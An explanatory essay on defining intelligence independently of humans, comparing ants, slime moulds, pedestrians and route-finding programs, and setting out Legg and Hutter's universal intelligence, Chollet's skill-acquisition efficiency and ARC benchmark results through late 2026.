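# Intelligence in Animals, Societies and Machines: One Concept for All Three

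## Why define intelligence without reference to humans

Intelligence is, loosely, the ability to solve problems and reach goals. For a long time, researchers studied it separately in people, animals and machines. According to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's *Defining intelligence*, strong interest in animal intelligence began at the end of the 1800s, the search for a definition of human intelligence that ignores schooling and culture began in the early 1900s, and the first definitions of machine intelligence appeared in the middle of that century. Some researchers now want one definition for all three. Such a definition names no species, body or material, so any system can in principle meet it, whether it is a person, an octopus, an ant colony or a computer program.

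A single definition of intelligence would have to cover abilities such as route-finding. Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, analysed phone traces of 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. The walkers consistently took longer routes than the shortest available, and they tended to take different routes out and back. A model in which walkers favour streets that point toward the destination fitted these choices better than one in which they try to minimise distance but misjudge it.

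*An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains that ants lay scent trails that evaporate, and that longer trails fade first because ants pass along them less often. No single ant needs to compare whole routes. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell without a nervous system. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes how it fills a maze with its body and then withdraws until only one tube remains, along the shortest path between two pieces of food.

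The fourth system is a program that finds the shortest route on a map. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method, starts at one junction and works outward, each time settling the shortest route to the nearest junction it has not yet dealt with. It always finds the shortest route, and on a map with $n$ junctions and $m$ stretches of road, the number of steps grows in proportion to $m + n\log n$. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only about $m\log^{2/3} n$ steps, which is fewer when each junction joins only a few roads.

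Judged by path length alone, the program is perfect, the slime mould matched it in a small maze, and the people did worse. Hardly anyone would conclude that the people are less intelligent than the mould.

### Definition, measurement and mechanism

Comparing systems with humans is a problem partly because it confuses three questions: what intelligence is, which requires a definition; how much of it a system has, which requires a measurement; and how the system achieves it, which requires an explanation of the mechanism.

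In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) classes this as an operational definition, one that defines a concept by the procedure for detecting it, and considers it fruitful because people's scores on different subtests correlate with each other and with what they achieve outside the test. But the definition is hard to apply beyond humans. An IQ score gives a person's standing relative to other people. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that such a relative score makes little sense for machines, whose abilities differ by many orders of magnitude and change with the technology. The test items don't suit machines either. Repeating back a string of digits is a reasonable task for a child, but McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial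 Intelligence?*, calls it trivial for even extremely limited computers.

Even a well-chosen test gives only indirect evidence. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how the capacity shows on one occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of students, who can pass a test by cheating or fail it from anxiety despite knowing the material. Performance can also differ from competence in language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of the false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A child may fail this test because the wording confused her, and a model may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities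 it gives to the possible answers show the relevant competence.

What a system achieves is a separate question from the mechanism behind it. Argentine ants choose efficiently at forks in a trail, and some earlier simulations assumed that each ant takes the geometry of the fork into account. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* describes robots that could only wander and avoid obstacles, with no means of detecting a fork. They behaved at forks much as the ants do. This result changes the explanation of what an individual ant does, but the colony's achievement is the same.

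Researchers disagree about whether the definition of intelligence should include mechanism. Chen and colleagues argue in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, and that performance should settle the question even though nobody can explain in detail how the abilities arose. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) discusses their article and objects that a system may fail a benchmark because it lacks a capacity or only because it lacked the training material, and the score is the same either way. This is a good argument for better tests but a weaker one for including mechanism in the definition, since new material would distinguish the two cases without anyone examining the system's internals.

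McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, included mechanism in his definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". When asked whether there was a solid definition that did not relate it to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. A definition based on what a system can do does not require settling that question.

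### The case for leaving humans out

One argument is that different materials can do the same job. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) requires a definition to assign the same value to the same computation whether it runs on paper, silicon or neural tissue. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a material's physics limits how intelligent a system made from it can be, and that a logically valid algorithm can still waste energy. This disagreement is about how much intelligence a material allows. Claiming that tissue allows more than silicon still requires measuring both by a standard that mentions neither material.

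A second argument comes from evolution. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) note in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* that eyes arose independently in several lineages, and the same seems to be true of some cognitive abilities. In *What is intelligent life?*, Desmond and Haslam describe jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* that plan a complicated route to their prey and then follow it after the prey has gone out of sight. The ancestors of spiders and people diverged more than half a billion years ago, so this kind of planning probably evolved at least twice. A definition based on only one of the resulting brains would depend on an accident of ancestry. Pezzulo and Levin also speculate that any system facing the same problems is pushed toward similar solutions. They cite AI models of different designs that develop similar internal representations, though they concede that shared training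 data could explain this.

The third argument is that defining "intelligence" as what human brains do rules out the octopus and the program before anyone tests them. Pei Wang points out in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that almost everyone accepts "alien intelligence" as a meaningful phrase, whether or not aliens exist, but a definition that requires human behaviour makes it a contradiction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing for the Long Now Foundation, describes critics of AI who similarly hold that a model can only ever be a simulacrum of an intelligent entity, no matter what it does. They could be right about current models, but no observation of a model could count against their view.

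Anthropocentric definitions, which take human abilities as the standard, also tend to go out of date. Elaine Rich defined AI as the study of making computers do things that people currently do better. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) objects that this ties the field to a changing list, since a task drops off as soon as a computer masters it. For animals, the problem is that the usual tasks favour human strengths, as Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* observes. Legg and Hutter give the example of rats, which learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through other senses.

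Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A human standard makes sense there because the charter is about human work, but it would be a poor way to study the intelligence of a slime mould.

### Rivers, thermostats and William James

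The standard objection to a broad definition of intelligence is that it includes everything. Wolfram presses this objection harder than most in *A New Kind of Science*. A definition based on learning and memory would include a fluid that carves a lasting channel into a solid surface, since the fluid has, in a sense, stored its past and changed its later behaviour. One based on adaptation would include a fluid flowing round an obstacle, because it settles into the pattern that wastes the least energy. Sophisticated computation is also too broad a criterion, since Wolfram, in *Intelligence in the Universe*, expects to find it throughout nature, including in the weather. He guesses that no general definition exists, and that any workable one will depend on particular details of human intelligence.

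Pezzulo and Levin start from a definition of intelligence that people attribute to the American psychologist William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". James, writing in 1890, was looking for the mark of a mind, but his examples also illustrate this definition. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or goes round it. Air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, whereas a frog in the same position swims back down and finds the rim.

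So the test is to block the usual path and see what happens. A river gets past many obstacles, but only by flowing downhill. In a closed basin it ends as a lake, even if the sea is just over the ridge, because water does not flow uphill to reach lower ground. A thermostat has something like a goal but only one means of reaching it. If the heater is disconnected, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal to switch it on. Reid describes a suitable test given to slime moulds, in which a U-shaped trap stands between the cell and a source of sugar, so that heading straight for the sugar fails.

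This does not clearly separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. Pezzulo and Levin treat holding a set point as the smallest sort of goal, which would seem to put the thermostat at the bottom of the scale rather than off it. They also distrust quick verdicts and advise testing a system instead. A simple loop that steps through a list of numbers may well lack the flexibility James's formula requires, but some sorting algorithms can work around defects even though nobody programmed them to.

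A more awkward problem is who decides what the goal is. *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (2011) proves that a mathematical model of the slime mould's flow converges on the shortest path. This is a result about the equations, and *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics* (2020) cautions that they capture at best parts of the mould's behaviour. It also adopts a definition of computing under which the mould does not compute at all. In *Model organism as boundary object*, Dębińska (2026) finds that comparisons between the mould's networks and human ones rest on analogy, metaphor and equivocation. According to Reid, the cell needs to cover its food while remaining one connected body, and a short tube happens to help it do that.

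The pedestrians weren't minimising distance either, or not only distance. Bongiorno and colleagues suggest that they trade the physical effort of walking against the mental effort of planning. The ranking that put people below a slime mould scored them on a goal they were not pursuing. James's test also helps a little here, because the outcome that stays constant when conditions change is evidence about the goal, whatever the observer was interested in.

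### What seventy definitions share

A system can satisfy James's formula while solving only a single problem. If a road on the map is closed, for example, Dijkstra's algorithm finds a different route to the same place. The usual fix is to require breadth as well.

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, and found three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an agent, a system that acts in surroundings, called its environment, that respond with observations and results. It is related to the agent's success at some goal. It also depends on how well the agent copes with different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter treat learning as implied, since an agent that could not learn would not succeed in many environments.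 They summarize intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is also the informal version of universal intelligence, their mathematical measure.

The definitions agree less than this suggests. Nine of the 18 from AI researchers contain the word "goal" or "goals". Only two of the 35 from psychologists do, although a few others mention an objective or an end in view. None of the 18 collective definitions does, but twelve of them mention learning. The outliers include Boring's definition by tests, Lewis Terman's by abstract thinking, Howard Gardner's by the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values, and V. A. C. Henmon's, "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". A definition centred on goals therefore reflects how AI researchers tend to define intelligence more than it reflects a consensus across the fields. Its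 advantage is that it applies to ants and programs, which Gardner's plainly does not.

Desmond and Haslam, both archaeologists, would say that this scatter of abilities is itself the finding. In their view, intelligence is a label people apply to a mix of separate traits that helped human ancestors survive. Because these traits occur together in people, we expect the same elsewhere, and assume that a sea otter that uses tools might also count or plan ahead. Their warning seems right. It is a good objection to any definition that treats one ability as a sign of the rest, but a weaker one to a definition based on goals and environments, which leaves it to experiment whether the abilities occur together.

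### Knowledge and consciousness

Henmon's definition included what a person already knows, but most later ones leave that out for good reason. A taxi driver with thirty years in Boston will beat a newcomer across town, but that is little evidence of which of them would cope better in Osaka. Wang calls ability at a particular task "skill" or "expertise" and keeps "intelligence" for the general capacity to acquire skills. The two go together closely enough in humans that people don't distinguish them in everyday speech, but computers often have one without the other.

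*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* uses a score to try to distinguish working out answers from looking them up. The score is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's description. A table that lists the answer to every question has to grow with every answer, so its score falls toward zero. A short procedure that keeps producing new answers has a score that grows without limit. The score does make the distinction, but it appears to rate a few lines of route-finding code very highly, so it can't be a complete definition of intelligence.

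Consciousness is also distinct from intelligence. A system is conscious if it has experiences, so that being it feels like something. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that only a system that builds and maintains itself, as living things do, could be conscious. If that is correct, a route-finding program feels nothing, but this doesn't make its routes any longer. Desmond and Haslam point out that people, too, often solve problems through hunches and other unconscious processes. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence* programme, which aims to map possible biological, artificial and hybrid intelligences, accordingly has a separate project on consciousness.

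James's contemporaries did not separate intelligence from feeling. If an experimenter put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wiped it off with its right foot; if the experimenter then removed that foot, the frog would often use the left. Some physiologists took this as a sign of purpose, even of conscious intelligence, in the spinal cord. The behaviour is good evidence that the frog had a second means to the same end, but it does not show whether anything in the frog felt the acid.

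## Two formal definitions: success across environments and efficiency of learning

"The ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" becomes a formal definition only once someone specifies which environments count, how much each one counts and what success in it means. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence specifies all three in one formula, which rates an agent by what it achieves. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different formula, in which a system rates lower the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed, so a system can score high on a task and still have low intelligence.

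### Universal intelligence, step by step

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter define an agent $\pi$ purely by its behaviour, as the probability of each next action given any possible history of the exchange. They define an environment $\mu$ in the same way, as the probability of each next perception given the history. Neither definition mentions what happens inside, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

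An experimenter can tell a person the goal, but can't explain it to a dog, and an unfamiliar machine may not understand language either. So Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers do. Every perception includes a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The environment determines what earns the reward, such as winning a game or finding food.

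In their example, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, that policy earns only 18 cents a round, while always guessing 2 earns 81 cents. An agent that keeps count of the heads will notice the bias and switch to guessing 2. An agent that cannot learn will do well in one version of the game and badly in the other.

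Adding up rewards over time raises a question about patience. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round and sticks with it, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then finds a way to earn 1.0. After 100 rounds their totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 rounds they are about 900 and 936. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, the usual fix is to shrink future rewards by a constant factor each round. But any such factor also fixes how far ahead the agent should look (about 20 rounds for a factor of 0.95), and some tasks will always need a longer view. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that each environment sets its own timetable. The agent's expected success in $\mu$ is then

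$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,],$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ takes the average over all the ways the exchange could go. Rewards that the agent misses while it is still learning lower this total, so the measure does give some credit for learning fast.

The "wide range" consists of every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This excludes environments that nobody could run as a test, but it still leaves infinitely many, and they can't all have the same positive weight if the total is to be finite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is also the answer expected on an intelligence test, even though the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3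 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

To make "simple" precise, they use the description length $K(\mu)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves it. Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum over the set $E$ of all these environments:

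$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with description lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) A specialist scores 1 in A and 0 in B and C. A generalist scores 0.5 in A and 0.9 in both B and C.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Specialist: success | Specialist: weighted | Generalist: success | Generalist: weighted |
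|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1125 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | | 0.25 | | 0.27 |

The generalist wins narrowly, even though it is worse in the environment that counts most. This is the kind of result Legg and Hutter want. They contrast the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

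AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, weights each by $2^{-K}$, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The measure uses the same weights, so choosing actions this way also maximizes the score. No computer could run AIXI exactly.

### How the ranking depends on the programming language

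The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a different language has a short built-in command for environment A, so that $K(A)$ is 1 instead of 2. The weight of A doubles to 0.5. The specialist now scores higher than the generalist, 0.50 to about 0.39, although neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians usually answer this sort of worry by pointing out that any general-purpose language can run programs from any other with the help of a translator of fixed length, so changing the language (or "reference machine") changes every $K$ by at most a constant. That constant is harmless in much of the theory, but here it appears in an exponent. One bit was enough to reverse the ranking above, and a translator of 100 bits would allow the weight of an environment to change by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

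Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They proved that for any computable agent, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the best possible. AIXI built with one reference machine can also score close to the worst possible when judged with another. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter himself had invented with Legg, is "entirely subjective".

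Leike and Hutter also showed that, among all computable environments, no agent ever does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Such an agent would rank higher in any language, so at least these easy cases could have been ranked without weights. For any two agents that behave differently at some point, one environment gives high rewards from then on for what the first agent did and none for what the second did, and another environment does the reverse.

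Allowing only simple languages, with no special commands for anyone's favourite environment, would probably exclude the most perverse cases, but someone would have to decide which languages are simple, and in which language to measure that. The formula therefore seems able to rank agents once people have agreed on a language, but not to give a neutral ranking of a person and an octopus, whose strengths lie in different environments.

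### Computation, reward and simplicity

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because the sum is infinite and there is no general method for finding $K$. One can produce a short program for an environment, but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. Legg and Hutter distinguish a definition of intelligence from a test of it, which seems to answer this objection, provided that someone can build a reasonable approximation. Legg and Veness (2011) built one for simple programs in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They still had to choose a programming language, and they used a minimal one, generating short programs in it at random to serve as environments. Several learning algorithms ranked roughly as researchers would expect, with an approximation of AIXI on top.

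A more serious omission is the time and resources that thinking takes. The formula sets no limit on how long an agent can take to act, so an agent that considers each move for a million years scores the same as one that makes the same moves at once. An animal that thought too long about how to escape a predator would be caught. One could reply that speed is separate from intelligence, or add a clock to the environments so that slow answers lose reward. Other researchers make efficiency central to intelligence, as in the Santa Fe Institute's "less is more" view, or in Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency, which compares the resources an agent uses with those used by random search.

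Critics also object that reward comes from outside, whereas people and animals have goals of their own. Legg and Hutter reply that rewards are more flexible than they look. In a narrow sense a dog in training always has the same goal, more treats, but the trainer can use treats to teach it almost any trick. They admit that when an animal is given only rewards, it has to work out what the task is as well as solve it, so it may fail because it never realised what the treats were for. Someone also has to choose the reward. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Choosing the measure of success was also a problem in the comparison of pedestrians with a slime mould.

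In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) raise a separate objection to the weights. They welcome judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the real ones. Simple and complex things coexist throughout nature and society, as when particles combine into galaxies and people into firms and nations. They contrast this use of Occam's razor with a more modest defence of simplicity from statistical learning theory, where preferring simple hypotheses is a means to better predictions and does not assume that the truth is simple.

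Part of the preference for simple environments is mathematically unavoidable. There are only finitely many programs below any given length, so any set of weights with a finite total has to shrink toward zero as environments get more complex. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with each extra bit of program length, which gives a few very short programs most of the influence. A slower decline could also keep the total finite.

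Dominitz and Manski use decision theory rather than proposing better weights. The first step is to discard any option that another option matches in every possible state of the world and beats in at least one. They say there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, only reasonable ways. That is probably right, but accepting it means giving up on having one number for intelligence. If the options are agents and the possible states are all computable environments, Leike and Hutter's result means that the first step discards no agents.

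### Tests for people, animals and machines

Psychologists used similar tests long before the formula. In Raven's progressive matrices, a person sees a short sequence of shapes and picks the one that continues it. Legg and Hutter point out that the right answer follows from the simplest pattern that fits, so the test partly measures how well a person applies Occam's razor. In the late 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo made this idea precise with the C-test, in which each item is a letter sequence with a calculated complexity. People did worse on the more complex items, as expected if complexity is what makes such puzzles hard.

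A very simple program can do well on such puzzles. *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a small program that scored around the human average on several published tests. It could do nothing else, so the correlations that make a person's IQ score informative did not hold for it.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring Universal Intelligence*, tried to design a test that would work for any human, animal or machine, however fast or slow. They replaced $K$ with a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Unlike $K$, this measure can be calculated, and it no longer counts a short program as simple if it runs for a very long time. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that an agent acting at random gets zero on average. The test begins with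 easy, fast exercises and adjusts the difficulty and pace to the subject's performance. The tester can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more reliable score.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents*, built a simplified version and gave it to a small group of people and to Q-learning, a standard learning program. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of the reward from each action in each situation, and updates the relevant entry after every move. Both the people and the program moved around a few connected cells in which one object left good rewards and another left bad ones. The people saw only abstract symbols, so that everyday knowledge would not help them. The program scored about as well as the people.

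The team took the result as a reason to question the test, especially its choice of environments, and not as evidence that a table of numbers is as intelligent as a person. Each exercise started from scratch, so nothing a person learned in one helped in the next. The environments also contained no one to compete with, imitate or talk to, and randomly generated programs will very rarely contain anything like that. Members of the same group then proposed choosing environments that contain other agents, since natural intelligence evolved among other animals.

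People learn languages, trades and board games, and a table-based program of this kind does not, so a test on which they tie must have sampled too narrow a range of environments. Without this evidence, rejecting the result because it contradicts intuition would be circular, and a formula that is overruled whenever it conflicts with intuition is of little use. The narrow range of environments would also make a tie or a win for an animal on a test like this hard to interpret.

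### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task, or even at many tasks, reveals little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill by writing the solution into a program or giving it more and more examples. The program will then perform better at that task, but may be no better at anything else. Its score mainly reflects the developers' intelligence. Human IQ tests partly avoid this problem because test-takers have had broadly similar lives and have not usually practised on the items.

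So Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for the built-in knowledge and experience it uses. The formula has three main terms for each task. All of them are shares of the information in the shortest program that performs the task at the required level:

- Priors, $P$, are the share of this information that the system had before it started.
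- Experience, $E$, is the share that it received while learning. Irrelevant or repeated data do not count.
- Generalisation difficulty, $GD$, is the share that the training examples leave out, so that even their best possible summary would not be enough to do the task.

Leaving out some averaging, a task on which the system reaches the required skill level $\theta$ contributes

$$\theta \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

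to its intelligence. The full version averages over the different courses of training that would get the system to that level, and then over all the tasks in a chosen scope, with more weight for tasks that matter more.

Suppose two systems both reach a level of 0.7 at a task where half of the solution goes beyond the training examples, so $GD$ is 0.5. Each began with a tenth of the necessary information. The fast learner needed experience of 0.2, so its score is $0.7 \times 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.2)$, or about 1.17. The heavily trained system needed experience of 0.9, so its score is only 0.35, even though the two would look the same to anyone watching them do the task at that level.

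As in Legg and Hutter's formula, the information terms in Chollet's are lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly and they depend on the programming language. Chollet also replaces the weighting by simplicity with a scope of tasks that somebody has to choose. He considers this choice unavoidable because no system, human beings included, is general across every conceivable task. He thinks the sensible scope for a practical test is the range of tasks that people can do. The formula doesn't refer to any species, but the tests based on it use human abilities as the standard.

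Counting priors against a system also has odd consequences for animals. If a *Portia* spider inherits most of its ability to plan a detour, then $P$ is large and the plan adds little to the spider's score. The score therefore doesn't measure what the spider can do, although one could consistently credit evolution for the plan, just as one credits Deep Blue's engineers for its chess.

### The ARC puzzles

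Chollet published the definition with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change such as filling in every enclosed shape. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. As in Raven's matrices, the solver has to find a simple pattern, but here they draw the answer instead of picking it from a list.

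The design tries to control each term of the formula. The puzzles assume only "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, so humans and machines should start with comparable priors. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. Each also has its own rule, and the scored puzzles are kept secret, so solvers must generalise. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format with harder rules.

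ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of allowed actions, but isn't told the objects, rules or goal and has to discover them by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the number people used, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Since every action gives the player experience of the game, this is the closest the ARC tests have come to measuring Chollet's $E$.

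ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, changed this baseline, which was at first the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, since one unlucky early guess in an unfamiliar game could dominate a player's score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, from tests with about 500 members of the public. A score of 100% is still well above what a typical person gets. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) put the average human tester at about 48%.

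### Scores and costs in late 2026

AI systems have come close to solving the two sets of grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Good scores are also cheap. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a Chinese model scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for two cents a task and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for four cents. For comparison, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a task.

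Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware and solve a fully hidden set of puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the December 4, 2026 results, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. The best verified score was 0.51% at the launch in March. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 81.2% by December. These scores are for ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. A "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026)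 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with this harness and that ARC Prize confirmed the result.

| Test | System | Score | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 per task | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen's system, offline | 91.25% | – | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – | ARC Prize |
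| ARC-AGI-2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 per task | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | – | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 for the full run | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | – | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | $18,817 for the full run | ARC Prize |

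ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources. That is a reasonable goal, but Chollet's formula counts information rather than money, and a system can be efficient with one but not the other. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average, so it needed less experience of the games than people did. But it was far from frugal with other resources. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, and estimates that the electricity to power a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

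Counting actions also leaves out what a player knew before the game began. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and Chollet's formula would count the relevant part of that learning against it. People have decades of experience too, in many cases including video games. The ARC-AGI-3 score measures how efficiently a player learns a new game given its background, which is only part of skill-acquisition efficiency as Chollet defined it.

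The gap between the harnesses makes it unclear which system the score describes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% or 38.3% on the public games, depending on whether two settings for keeping and condensing its earlier work were on. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all users, but not harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. This follows from the definition, because knowledge an engineer builds in for the test is a prior.

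The line can be hard to draw, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition entries that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents test their guesses with short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Nobody trained the model on the test games, but people designed it to work this way, and Frieder attributes the result to many such choices about design and training rather than to any single component. Scientists are also taught to write down failed hypotheses, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it, though Chollet's formula would count that teaching as experience.

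Even a perfect score is limited evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize says that it does not consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most real problems. TecStudio reports that users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained of odd interruptions and repeated steps in long tasks, and that the model scored the same as its predecessor on a coding index. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, is supposed to test whether systems can invent new ideas. ARC Prize has always said that it would keep making new tests as AI improved. This is sensible, but it means that the practical standard moves, much as Elaine Rich's definition of AI did.

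### A pair that the two definitions rank differently

Suppose the fast learner and the heavily trained system from the example above now enter environments A, B and C, which keep their original weights. The fast learner succeeds at a level of 0.7 in all three, for a weighted total of 0.28. The heavily trained system has kept improving and succeeds at 0.9, for a total of 0.37. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore ranks the heavily trained system first. If the earlier numbers are typical of all three tasks, Chollet's measure ranks the fast learner first, with a score more than three times as high.

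The two definitions can rank real systems differently. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Its only training data was about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the answers to the test items hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 Flash does much better on both and can also write, translate and program, while Vakde's model can only solve grid puzzles. By Legg and Hutter's measure, with any ordinary reference machine, DeepSeek's model is surely more intelligent. But it needed vastly more training data, and Vakde's model probably learned more about grid puzzles per unit of relevant experience.

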